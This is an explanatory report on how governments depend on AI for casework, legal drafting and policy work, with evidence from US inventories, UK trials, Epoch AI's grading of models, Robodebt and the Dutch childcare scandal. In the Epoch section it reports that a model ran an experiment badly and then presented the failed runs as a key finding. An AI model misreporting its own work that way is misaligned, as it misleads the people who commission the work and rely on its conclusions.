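# Dependence on AI in government administration, legal work and policy-making

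## What does it mean for a public institution to depend on AI?

Public institutions in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their ordinary work. Benefit offices use it to check claims, prosecutors use it to draft decisions, and ministries have begun using it to estimate the cost of new regulations. An institution depends on AI when it could no longer do such work to the same standard in acceptable time without the system. Heavy use alone does not make an institution dependent, since an office may run every file through a model and still be able to return to its old methods next week. An office can also depend on AI that it uses for a single step, if none of its remaining staff can do that step.

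### Cases, legal work and policy

Deciding cases means applying the law to one person or firm that has claimed a benefit, filed a tax return or asked for a visa. The number of cases is very large. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the State Pension and other benefits for around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on welfare payments in 2025-26, according to *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026), a study by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor.

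In Michigan, for example, software called MiCARA checks claims for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, before anyone approves them. It uses AI alongside fixed rules to search for errors and inconsistencies, and an eligibility specialist then decides the claim. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) cites state figures of 17,500 reviews and $150,000 in potential payment errors over three months, or less than nine dollars a review. Officials have not disclosed how often the software flags a case wrongly. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the DWP is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age, for review by staff, who make all the decisions.

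Legal work includes advice, research, court filings and judgments. Much of it consists of reading a file, finding the relevant law and writing up the result in a standard form. In Buenos Aires, the public prosecution service has automated repetitive judicial tasks since 2017, and in 2024 it began exploring the use of ChatGPT to analyse cases and draft decisions. Drafting time fell from an hour to ten minutes, according to the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025), a review of 200 government uses of AI.

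Policy-making covers consultations, regulations, bills and briefings for ministers. It includes rulemaking, in which a government agency issues binding regulations under powers granted by a legislature. Officials preparing a regulation often have to estimate what it will cost people and firms to comply. Germany's Federal Statistical Office is exploring an AI system that finds the relevant passages in the legal text and predicts this cost, so that officials can spend their time on complex cases.

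Government administration, legal work and policy-making differ in who is likely to notice a mistake. A family that loses its food aid notices at once, even if it does not know why. In a lawsuit, the other side has a motive to check every citation. A poor cost estimate in the papers behind a regulation may go unnoticed because nobody has a similar reason to check it.

### How the systems work and how they err

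"AI" covers software that works and fails in quite different ways. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into five classes by what each lets officials and citizens do, such as inspect or contest a decision. Two of the classes are kinds of predictive model, so four names are enough for most purposes. The paper also reviews widely cited research on AI in government. It reports that 31% of the papers reviewed were motivated by one type of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

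A rule-based system applies "if this, then that" rules that people have written, such as a formula for a benefit. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* (2025) notes that some experts would not call such a system AI. The typical error in a rule-based system is a wrong rule. Florida, Texas and California all run benefit platforms of this type, and when such platforms failed, the usual cause was a rule that someone had coded incorrectly or software that distorted the policy. A rule can also be unfair even when it works exactly as its author intended. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. The same error recurs in every case that fits the condition. Someone who can read the code has a fair chance of finding it, although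 thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

A predictive model learns from past cases to score new ones, such as for risk of fraud. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. Other models are so complex that even experts cannot follow their logic, and an auditor can only run test cases and examine the results. The typical error of a predictive model is a biased or mistaken score. Amazon scrapped a model for screening job applications because it had learned from ten years of CVs to mark down those mentioning women's colleges or women's sports. No one had written a rule to do this, so there was no line of code to correct. Even a model without such a bias will misjudge some people, because it can only score a person from the records of similar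 people.

Large language models, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Their typical error is a false statement that reads as well as a true one. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city set up to guide business owners through local rules, told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. In legal work, the best-known error of this kind is the invented citation, a reference to a case, law or study that does not exist. Asking the model to explain its answer does not show whether the answer is true, since the explanation may not reflect how the model produced it. An outside company has usually trained the model, so a public institution can neither inspect nor control the training, and it may be tempted to trust the company's general test results instead of testing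 the model on the institution's own tasks.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a case-management system. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, so that it can fetch information from the state's databases and eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies. Agents typically go wrong by carrying a mistake through many steps. An agent that reads a weekly wage as a monthly one may go on to calculate the wrong benefit, write a letter about it and close the case. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them along the way, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.67). Checking the final letter is a weak safeguard against such mistakes, and Rystrøm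 and colleagues conclude that institutions need to monitor agents while they run and be able to step in.

### Adoption, reliance and dependence

Adoption means that an institution has an AI system and some of its staff use it. Reliance means that staff act on the system's output, whether or not they check it. Dependence means that the institution's work would suffer without the system. For example, a ministry has adopted AI if it buys chatbot licences and some of its officials use them. An official who pastes a chatbot's summary into a briefing relies on it. The ministry depends on the chatbot if, in the month after the licences lapsed, the same officials could not produce equally good briefings on time.

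Reliance on AI can be well or badly placed. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. It occurs when someone accepts a wrong output or hands over a decision they should have kept. The paper distinguishes this from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the machine's process replace one's own judgement and learning, and notes that either can occur without the other.

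In an office, too, over-reliance on AI differs from dependence on it. An official who signs off a bad AI summary has over-relied, but the office is not dependent if five colleagues could have written a good one. An office that carefully checks every output may still be dependent, because it has enough people to check the work but too few to do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how individuals use chatbots, similarly does not count a preference for AI as dependency while other resources remain available and functional. Although the study concerns individuals, the same criterion works well for institutions.

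Relying too little on AI also does harm. An official who ignores a correct warning from an AI system may leave a claimant underpaid for months. The OECD counts delay in using AI among the risks for governments.

### When dependence becomes a problem

States already depend on technology that nobody proposes to remove. No tax office could work to its present standard without electricity or its database of taxpayers. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reports that the UK public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology and handles millions of online transactions a day. Few people would want all those transactions to go back to paper.

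Depending on electricity is comfortable because a power cut is obvious, a generator can bridge it, and one company's current is as good as another's. Ibrahim and colleagues argue similarly that people have become slower at mental arithmetic by relying on calculators, but that this matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They argue that language models are not yet reliable across the tasks people give them, and that the abilities at risk, such as critical reasoning and judgement, are the ones people need to recognise a wrong answer. As models improve, the concern about reliability weakens, but the concern about judgement probably does not, because users get little practice in catching errors when a system rarely makes them.

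Dependence on AI becomes a problem when the institution cannot detect errors, cannot take the work back, or has to accept whatever terms the supplier sets. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) discusses all three possibilities and treats AI as a case of delegation. It draws on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whom it cannot fully observe.

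Officials often cannot see how a complex model reached its result, which makes errors hard to detect. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks an output before or after it takes effect. Review works only to the extent that the reviewer resists automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

An institution can take work back from an AI system only if it has people who can do that work. Wuttke and colleagues argue that as a government reduces its human capacity, its delegation of work to AI becomes harder to reverse, even when the system performs badly or the public objects. An institution can guard against this with a fallback, a tested way of continuing the work when the AI system is unavailable or must be stopped.

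Dependence also shifts bargaining power to the supplier. Standard principal-agent theory assumes that the principal can make the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A public body cannot do this if it has lost its own expertise and relies on one company's tools and infrastructure.

Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use and hide the loss of control. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave a similar opinion, that overreliance grows unnoticed and becomes extremely hard to reverse once it is built into institutions. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen.

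### An invented example: fifty officials

Suppose a benefit office has 50 officials who each decide 10 cases a day. With AI, each can decide 30, and management cuts the staff to 20. Then the office loses the system, perhaps because a court stops its use or the supplier fails.

| Situation | Officials | Cases per official per day | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| With AI | 20 | 30 | 600 |
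| AI withdrawn, officials as fast as before | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| AI withdrawn, unaided speed down by a fifth | 20 | 8 | 160 |

In the worst case, the office decides 340 fewer cases a day than it did before it had AI. If the staff cut is counted first, the thirty missing officials account for 300 of these and the slower work of the remaining twenty for 40. If the slowdown is counted first, fifty officials at the reduced speed would decide 400 cases a day, so lost skill accounts for 100 of the lost cases and the staff cut for 240. The staff cut therefore accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the loss. Each official's unaided speed would have to fall by three-fifths, to four cases a day, before lost skill did as much harm as the staff cut.

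The backlog grows faster if the quicker service has attracted more claims. If 600 now arrive each day, the office falls behind by 440 a day, or 8,800 after twenty working days. Deciding 600 cases a day by hand at the reduced speed would take 75 officials, 50% more than the office ever had. The example leaves out the quality of decisions, and the one-fifth drop in speed is an assumption chosen to give round numbers. Officials in a real office might slow down less, or might make more mistakes instead.

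Until the AI was withdrawn, the office's ordinary statistics would look excellent, with a fifth more decisions from fewer than half the staff. In *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, Šucha (2026) sees this as a general weakness of public institutions, which measure output that AI keeps up and so miss the decline in what their staff can do. He proposes a dependency index that tracks what people can still do without the system. For the invented office, the index would be 160 cases, against a daily output of 600.

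### Where dependence comes from

A public institution can come to depend on AI in four ways. First, it may cut posts, or leave them empty, because AI covers the work. Second, its officials may lose an ability, or fail to acquire it, because a machine does the work. This is called deskilling, and Computer Weekly, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions weaker critical thinking and memory. Third, cheaper and faster handling may bring in more cases than people could manage by hand. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that this pressure may grow as citizens send their own AI agents to deal with the state. Fourth, switching costs (the money, time and lost work involved in moving to another company) may keep the institution with its current supplier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee already finds the UK public sector dependent on a small number of large technology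 providers.

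## How much government and policy work do AI systems do, and how well?

Governments count the AI systems they run, and surveys measure how many people use them, but neither figure shows how much of the work AI does. Both figures have risen fast. There is much less evidence on the quality of the work, and most of it is officials' own estimates of the time they saved.

### Counting uses in the US government

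The fullest official count of government AI uses comes from the United States. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, collects a list of AI uses from federal agencies. Each entry is one application of AI to one purpose, whether it serves a single laboratory or a whole department. OMB published the 2025 list on 14 April 2026. It has 3,611 entries, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

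GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise in use cases from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The rates differ because Brookings started from a higher 2024 total, which its percentages imply was about 2,130. Even the lower rate overstates how much agencies' use of AI changed. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the jump came from new reporting of research uses, not from any major change in actual use. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth rate to about 50%.

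Brookings found that nearly 60% of the listed AI uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed, and FedScoop reported that agencies had already retired roughly 9%. That leaves around 30% in regular operation, or about 1,100 uses across the civilian government.

Some of these uses affect the public directly. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses (52% of its list) support service delivery and benefits processing. The Department of Justice lists 170 for law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs lists 166 for health and medical services. Other uses enforce policy inside the government. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programmes, uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

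Large agencies account for 76% of all entries, and the 11 small agencies that took part listed only 60 uses in total. Outside companies do much of the development work. Among uses for which agencies disclosed the developer, Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of those in full deployment, against about half of those still in preparation. This may be because agencies can build a prototype themselves but need a company to run it at scale, or because newer projects rely more on in-house staff.

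### High-impact uses and missing ones

Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", a label that brings extra duties such as testing before deployment. This is the inventory's closest figure to a count of AI systems that help decide people's cases, but it depends heavily on how the label is defined. Under President Biden, the equivalent label covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed it to AI that is the "principal basis" for an outcome.

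A model that ranks claims for an official to examine can affect every result without being the principal basis for any of them. Agencies put 110 uses into a new category for systems they had presumed high-impact and then judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the "principal basis" wording to do this, and called the definition "extremely narrow". She also found 32 uses that had carried the older label in 2024 and lost it in 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Eight uses gained the label. The true number of consequential systems is therefore probably higher than 445, though nobody outside the agencies can say by how much. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the risk information OMB requires.

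The inventory also has large gaps by design. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, and Brookings notes that it does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit set up in 2025. The most important gap for everyday office work is in ordinary commercial products. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use such products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact.

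As a result, a chatbot open to thousands of officials may add one line to the inventory or none. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers wrote code with Anthropic's Claude, which the department's inventory does not mention. The State Department has a single entry for its internal chatbot, StateChat, which thousands of staff use to summarise, draft and translate. Neither the Treasury's missing entry nor the State Department's single one shows how much work staff do with these tools.

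GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an audit done for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies. Uses of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, grew from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses grew from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI's share of the total rose from about 6% to 25%, and it accounted for almost half of the growth.

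Suppliers can see how much people use their products, which an inventory cannot show. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (October 2026) reports that about 500 US federal, state and local government organisations use Claude and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. These are the supplier's own figures, from an announcement of a 40% discount for government customers. The announcement gives no starting level for the 20-fold rise, and it counts each organisation once regardless of how many users it has.

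### What officials and legislators report

Surveys capture everyday AI use that inventories miss, but their questions differ widely, so the percentages below cannot be used to rank one group against another.

| Who answered | What they reported | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislative staff | They use AI tools in legislative work | 20% (2024) | 44% (2025) |
| US state chief information officers | Their employees use generative AI in daily work | 53% (2024) | 82% |
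| US federal policymakers and senior staff | AI informs their perspective on a topic | 17% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

The first row comes from a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. State of the Art, a newsletter on technology in legislatures, cites the survey to show why it tracks pilots. Pluribus News (2025) reported that most states had no official policy on how legislative staff may use generative AI. The second row comes from Smart Cities Dive, and its 82% is the share of state technology chiefs who answered yes, not the share of state employees who use AI. A chief could truthfully answer yes if a few teams used it.

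The third row covers what influences policymakers. The consultancy Penta Group asked 2,060 people in Congress, the administration and federal agencies what shapes their views. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that AI now ranks on par with experts and web searches. Policymakers may still call an expert after reading a chatbot's answer, but a chatbot that informs their view of a bill is contributing to policy work even if it drafts none of the text.

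Most of this use is fairly simple. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. However, official permission is an imperfect guide to practice. Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, describes a meeting where officials from 23 parliaments discussed "shadow AI", the use by members and staff of tools that their institution has not approved. According to preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of parliaments, 88% of parliaments use AI.

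AI use has also spread rapidly among government lawyers over the past year, with federal and state agencies in the lead, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Government Legal Department Report* (2026). Many use it because their work is growing while staffing stays flat. One in five agencies has no policy on its use. The institute's parent company sells legal software, so it has an interest in the trend. These agencies are short of staff, like the invented benefit office, but their shortage came before the AI.

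Counts from outside the United States are harder to compare. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023, before most civil servants had a chatbot at work, and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). The OECD chose its 200 examples of government AI use from many countries for what others can learn from them, so they cannot show how common AI is in any one country.

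### What the UK trials measured

The UK government has published several evaluations of AI in its own offices. The largest tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on large language models that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. From October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations had access to it. The Government Digital Service, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes each per day, and 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it.

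Users estimated the 26 minutes themselves, which is about 6% of a working day of 7 hours 24 minutes. The experiment had no control group, and nobody timed the same tasks with and without Copilot. People are poor at judging how long a task would have taken under other conditions, and those who enjoy a tool may overestimate the time it saves. The 82% figure is more reliable because people can accurately report whether they like a tool, but it doesn't measure time saved.

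The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot over the same months with 1,000 Copilot licences, most of which went to volunteers. Its evaluation, published in 2025, combined a diary study with interviews and observed sessions in which users and non-users did the same tasks. Users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, and wrote emails slightly faster. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. In Excel, they analysed data more slowly and less accurately than non-users, even though participants had recorded time savings for data analysis in their diaries.

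That contradiction is the most useful finding in either study, because people reported a gain on a kind of task where the observed sessions showed a loss. Few sessions were observed, so their results are indicative at best. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, but it did not rule out that they could, and three months is a short time to reorganise work around a new tool.

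Consult, built by the government's own AI team, does the narrower job of sorting the public's free-text answers to policy consultations into themes. Officials otherwise have to read and sort thousands of answers themselves. Consult proposes a list of themes, lets officials correct it, and then assigns each answer to one or more themes. Its first live test was a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with more than 2,000 responses. Officials also reviewed every response by hand. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in 2025 that the two sets of results were nearly identical and that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes.

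Comparing the software with human coders is a far stronger test than asking users how they feel, and it suits sorting well because two coders' choices can be compared directly. But the officials and the software worked from the same list of themes, which the software had first proposed. The test could therefore show whether Consult sorts answers as people do, but little about whether people starting from nothing would have found a theme it missed. The ranking of themes can also stay stable when a rare but important objection is lost, such as a legal flaw spotted by one respondent, which may deserve more attention than the views of five hundred who dislike the proposal.

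The stakes for each person were much higher in the Home Office pilot, which tested a language model that summarises the long interview transcripts officials read when deciding asylum claims. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the model saved an average of 23 minutes per case. It also reports that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed these from the pilot. A second tool, which searches and summarises information about conditions in applicants' home countries, saved 37 minutes per case.

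An error rate of 9% is about one summary in eleven. In the pilot, the department removed the faulty summaries, but in routine use the official reading a summary would have to notice that it left out, say, a second arrest. The surest way to notice is to read the transcript that the summary was supposed to replace. Saved reading time also does not show whether the official reached the right decision, which only appeals or an independent review of the cases could help to establish.

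Self-reporting is just as common in the United States. NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), which covered 299 county employees in New York State, lists "measurable productivity gains" among its key findings, but it measured them by asking the 188 people who use the tools. Utah gave Anthropic's coding tool to 34 developers, and Anthropic states that 71% of them, or about 24 people, reported saving at least 20 hours over four weeks, which is at least an hour per working day. Programmers may well save more time than other officials do, but this figure is self-reported, like the 26 minutes.

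### Grading the finished work

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave AI systems real tasks from its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's. This is a more direct test of how well AI does office work, and a better guide to current ability, because the models in the UK trials were by then about two years old.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked each result against a list of what they would expect from a colleague, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back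 every one of those results if a person had submitted it, and the points may come from the easier items on the list.

When asked to carry out a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake would worry anyone who commissions policy research, because a reader who saw only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

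Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although they included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores can mislead because benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

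Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch is a small research institute, and its tasks are closest to those of a policy unit or a ministry's analysts. They provide little evidence about routine casework, which is more uniform and may be easier to automate. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement, and writing a standard letter to a claimant is closer to a clearly defined task. Later sections discuss the separate problems with tests of legal research tools and AI-drafted bills.

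### Why saved minutes may not improve a service

Suppose that an official takes 60 minutes to write a briefing. With AI, prompting and checking take 25 minutes, so the official appears to save 35. If one draft in three is unusable and the official has to start again, each briefing takes another 20 minutes on average (a third of 60), and the real saving falls to 15. If half the drafts are unusable, the official saves only five minutes. An official who forgets the unusable drafts will still report saving 35 minutes.

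Checking an AI system's work can take far longer than the work itself. In a later use of Consult, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, the software took about two hours and cost £240, according to the government, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. This was still far less work than reading every response by hand, but plans for future consultations should allow for the checking time, because checking requires skilled people.

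Even when AI saves officials time, the public may wait just as long. Suppose an asylum office can interview 100 applicants and decide 120 cases a week. If AI summaries let it decide 150, it still completes only 100, because each applicant must be interviewed first. If the bottleneck is deciding cases, faster decisions do shorten the queue, at least until more refusals reach the appeal courts and people wait there instead. Similarly, how much faster drafting helps a defendant in Buenos Aires depends on how long the file then waits for a hearing.

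Saving time improves results most directly when speed is the aim. Anthropic cites a state technology chief whose team responded to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. This is a customer's account in a supplier's announcement, but if it is accurate, the benefit is clear without a productivity study. Officials may also use the time saved to read difficult files more carefully, which would improve the service but not show up in counts of cases closed.

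Using the saved time to cut spending is harder. If 20,000 civil servants each save 26 minutes a day, the total is some 8,700 hours, the working time of about 1,170 people. But that time is spread across all of them, so no one is free for a whole day. A team of ten saves 4 hours 20 minutes a day between them, in short periods between meetings, and the department still pays the same salaries, plus the licences. To save money, it has to reorganise the work and leave posts empty. If it does this and the 26 minutes turns out to be an overestimate, it will be short of staff even while the system is running.

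## What happens when an automated decision about people is wrong?

When a public office makes a wrong decision, it harms people outside the office, who must notice the mistake and persuade officials to undo it. Three well-documented cases show how hard this can be. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a rule-based system, the Dutch tax office used a predictive model to check childcare benefit claims, and US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In all three cases, someone inside the government objected early, but those in charge continued.

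### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year, so the scheme divided that total equally among the 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

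Suppose Mia earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she earns nothing in that time. Her income for the year is $20,800, which averages out at $800 a fortnight, so the system sees $800 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefit. To turn this into a debt, suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, that the first $200 of earnings does not affect it, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (The real scales were more complicated.)

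| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $300 |

The system calculates that Mia received $300 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $3,900, half the benefit she was paid, when she actually owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the months she worked, but that doesn't cancel the error, because she claimed no benefit then.

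Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He had noticed the flaw in 2017, and his reaction, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, was that "they can't possibly have done that".

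Officials had sometimes used averaging before 2015, but they had also looked into individual discrepancies and could ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the person and asked them to explain the discrepancy. If they did not reply, or could not produce the evidence, it used the average. The scheme reached back to the 2010-11 financial year, so someone might need payslips from a casual job they had left six years earlier. Without an official to investigate each file, the department could go from starting about 20,000 such reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week by late 2016.

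The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of at most about A$4,300 per person, a large sum for anyone who has recently lived on benefits.

### The warnings about Robodebt

The department had reason to know that averaging was unlawful before it sent any letters. In 2014, government lawyers advised that the law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to ministers left out this advice. In 2018, an outside law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, and the officials who had commissioned it never asked for a final version.

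The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit disputes, also rejected income averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against the ones it lost, although an appeal could have led to a public ruling on the method. The department could therefore lose the same argument repeatedly and go on using the formula for everyone who had not complained.

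Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. These dates come from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry. The announcement came about five years after the first legal advice, when the government was facing a test case in the Federal Court, where it conceded that the debt in question was unlawful.

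One reason for the delay was that Robodebt began as a budget measure, and the government had counted the expected recoveries in its financial plans. To stop the scheme, ministers would have had to admit the mistake and find the missing money elsewhere. Officials could have gone back to investigating files by hand, but they would have handled far fewer, and the budget relied on the volume that only automation could deliver. The invented benefit office did not depend on automation in this way.

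The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in August 2022, found that averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The report made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

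The government began refunding debts based on averaged income in 2020 and settled a first class action the next year. Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a second claim, which the government agreed in 2025 to settle for a further A$475 million. The settlement's approval in June 2026 took the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That total is about 40% more than all the unlawful debts the scheme had raised.

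Even then, parliament had to pass a law to protect the money, because compensation can count as income and could have reduced recipients' benefits. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) describes a plan to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the bill in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). A dispute over the costs of the case continued, because the company that had funded the class action had appealed over its own payout in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

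### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Robodebt formula itself produced the debts. Software played a smaller part in the Dutch affair, although people often say that an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a predictive model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office did not need nationality in that form to assess the risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official who received a high-scoring file was not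 told why the model had selected it.

Such a model can also produce data that seem to confirm its bias. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 5% of the applications in each group contain an error. The model selects 400 files from the first group and 100 from the second, and officials find 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. If the unchecked files go into the training data as correct, the first group appears to make four times as many errors as the second. The next version of the model will then select more files from the first group for checking, although both groups have the same error rate.

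The model's scores did not determine whether a parent had committed fraud, how much they had to repay or whether they could pay in instalments. Some parents were harmed without being selected by the model, because anti-fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. In one well-known investigation, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families. It is therefore hard to say how many affected parents came to the tax office's attention because of a score.

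The worst financial harm came from how officials and courts applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers 90% of it (€10,800), and the parent has receipts for only €700 of the remaining €1,200. A proportionate rule would pay 90% of the €11,500 the parent can account for, which is €10,350, and reclaim €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owes €10,800, or 24 times as much.

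Officials then labelled many of the parents with these debts as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on thin evidence, and refused them a normal payment plan. Some families lost their homes or jobs. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019.

As in Australia, there had been warnings. In 2017, a legal adviser at the tax office wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly in the 300 families' case and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a critical report the same year. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed. The government resigned in January 2021.

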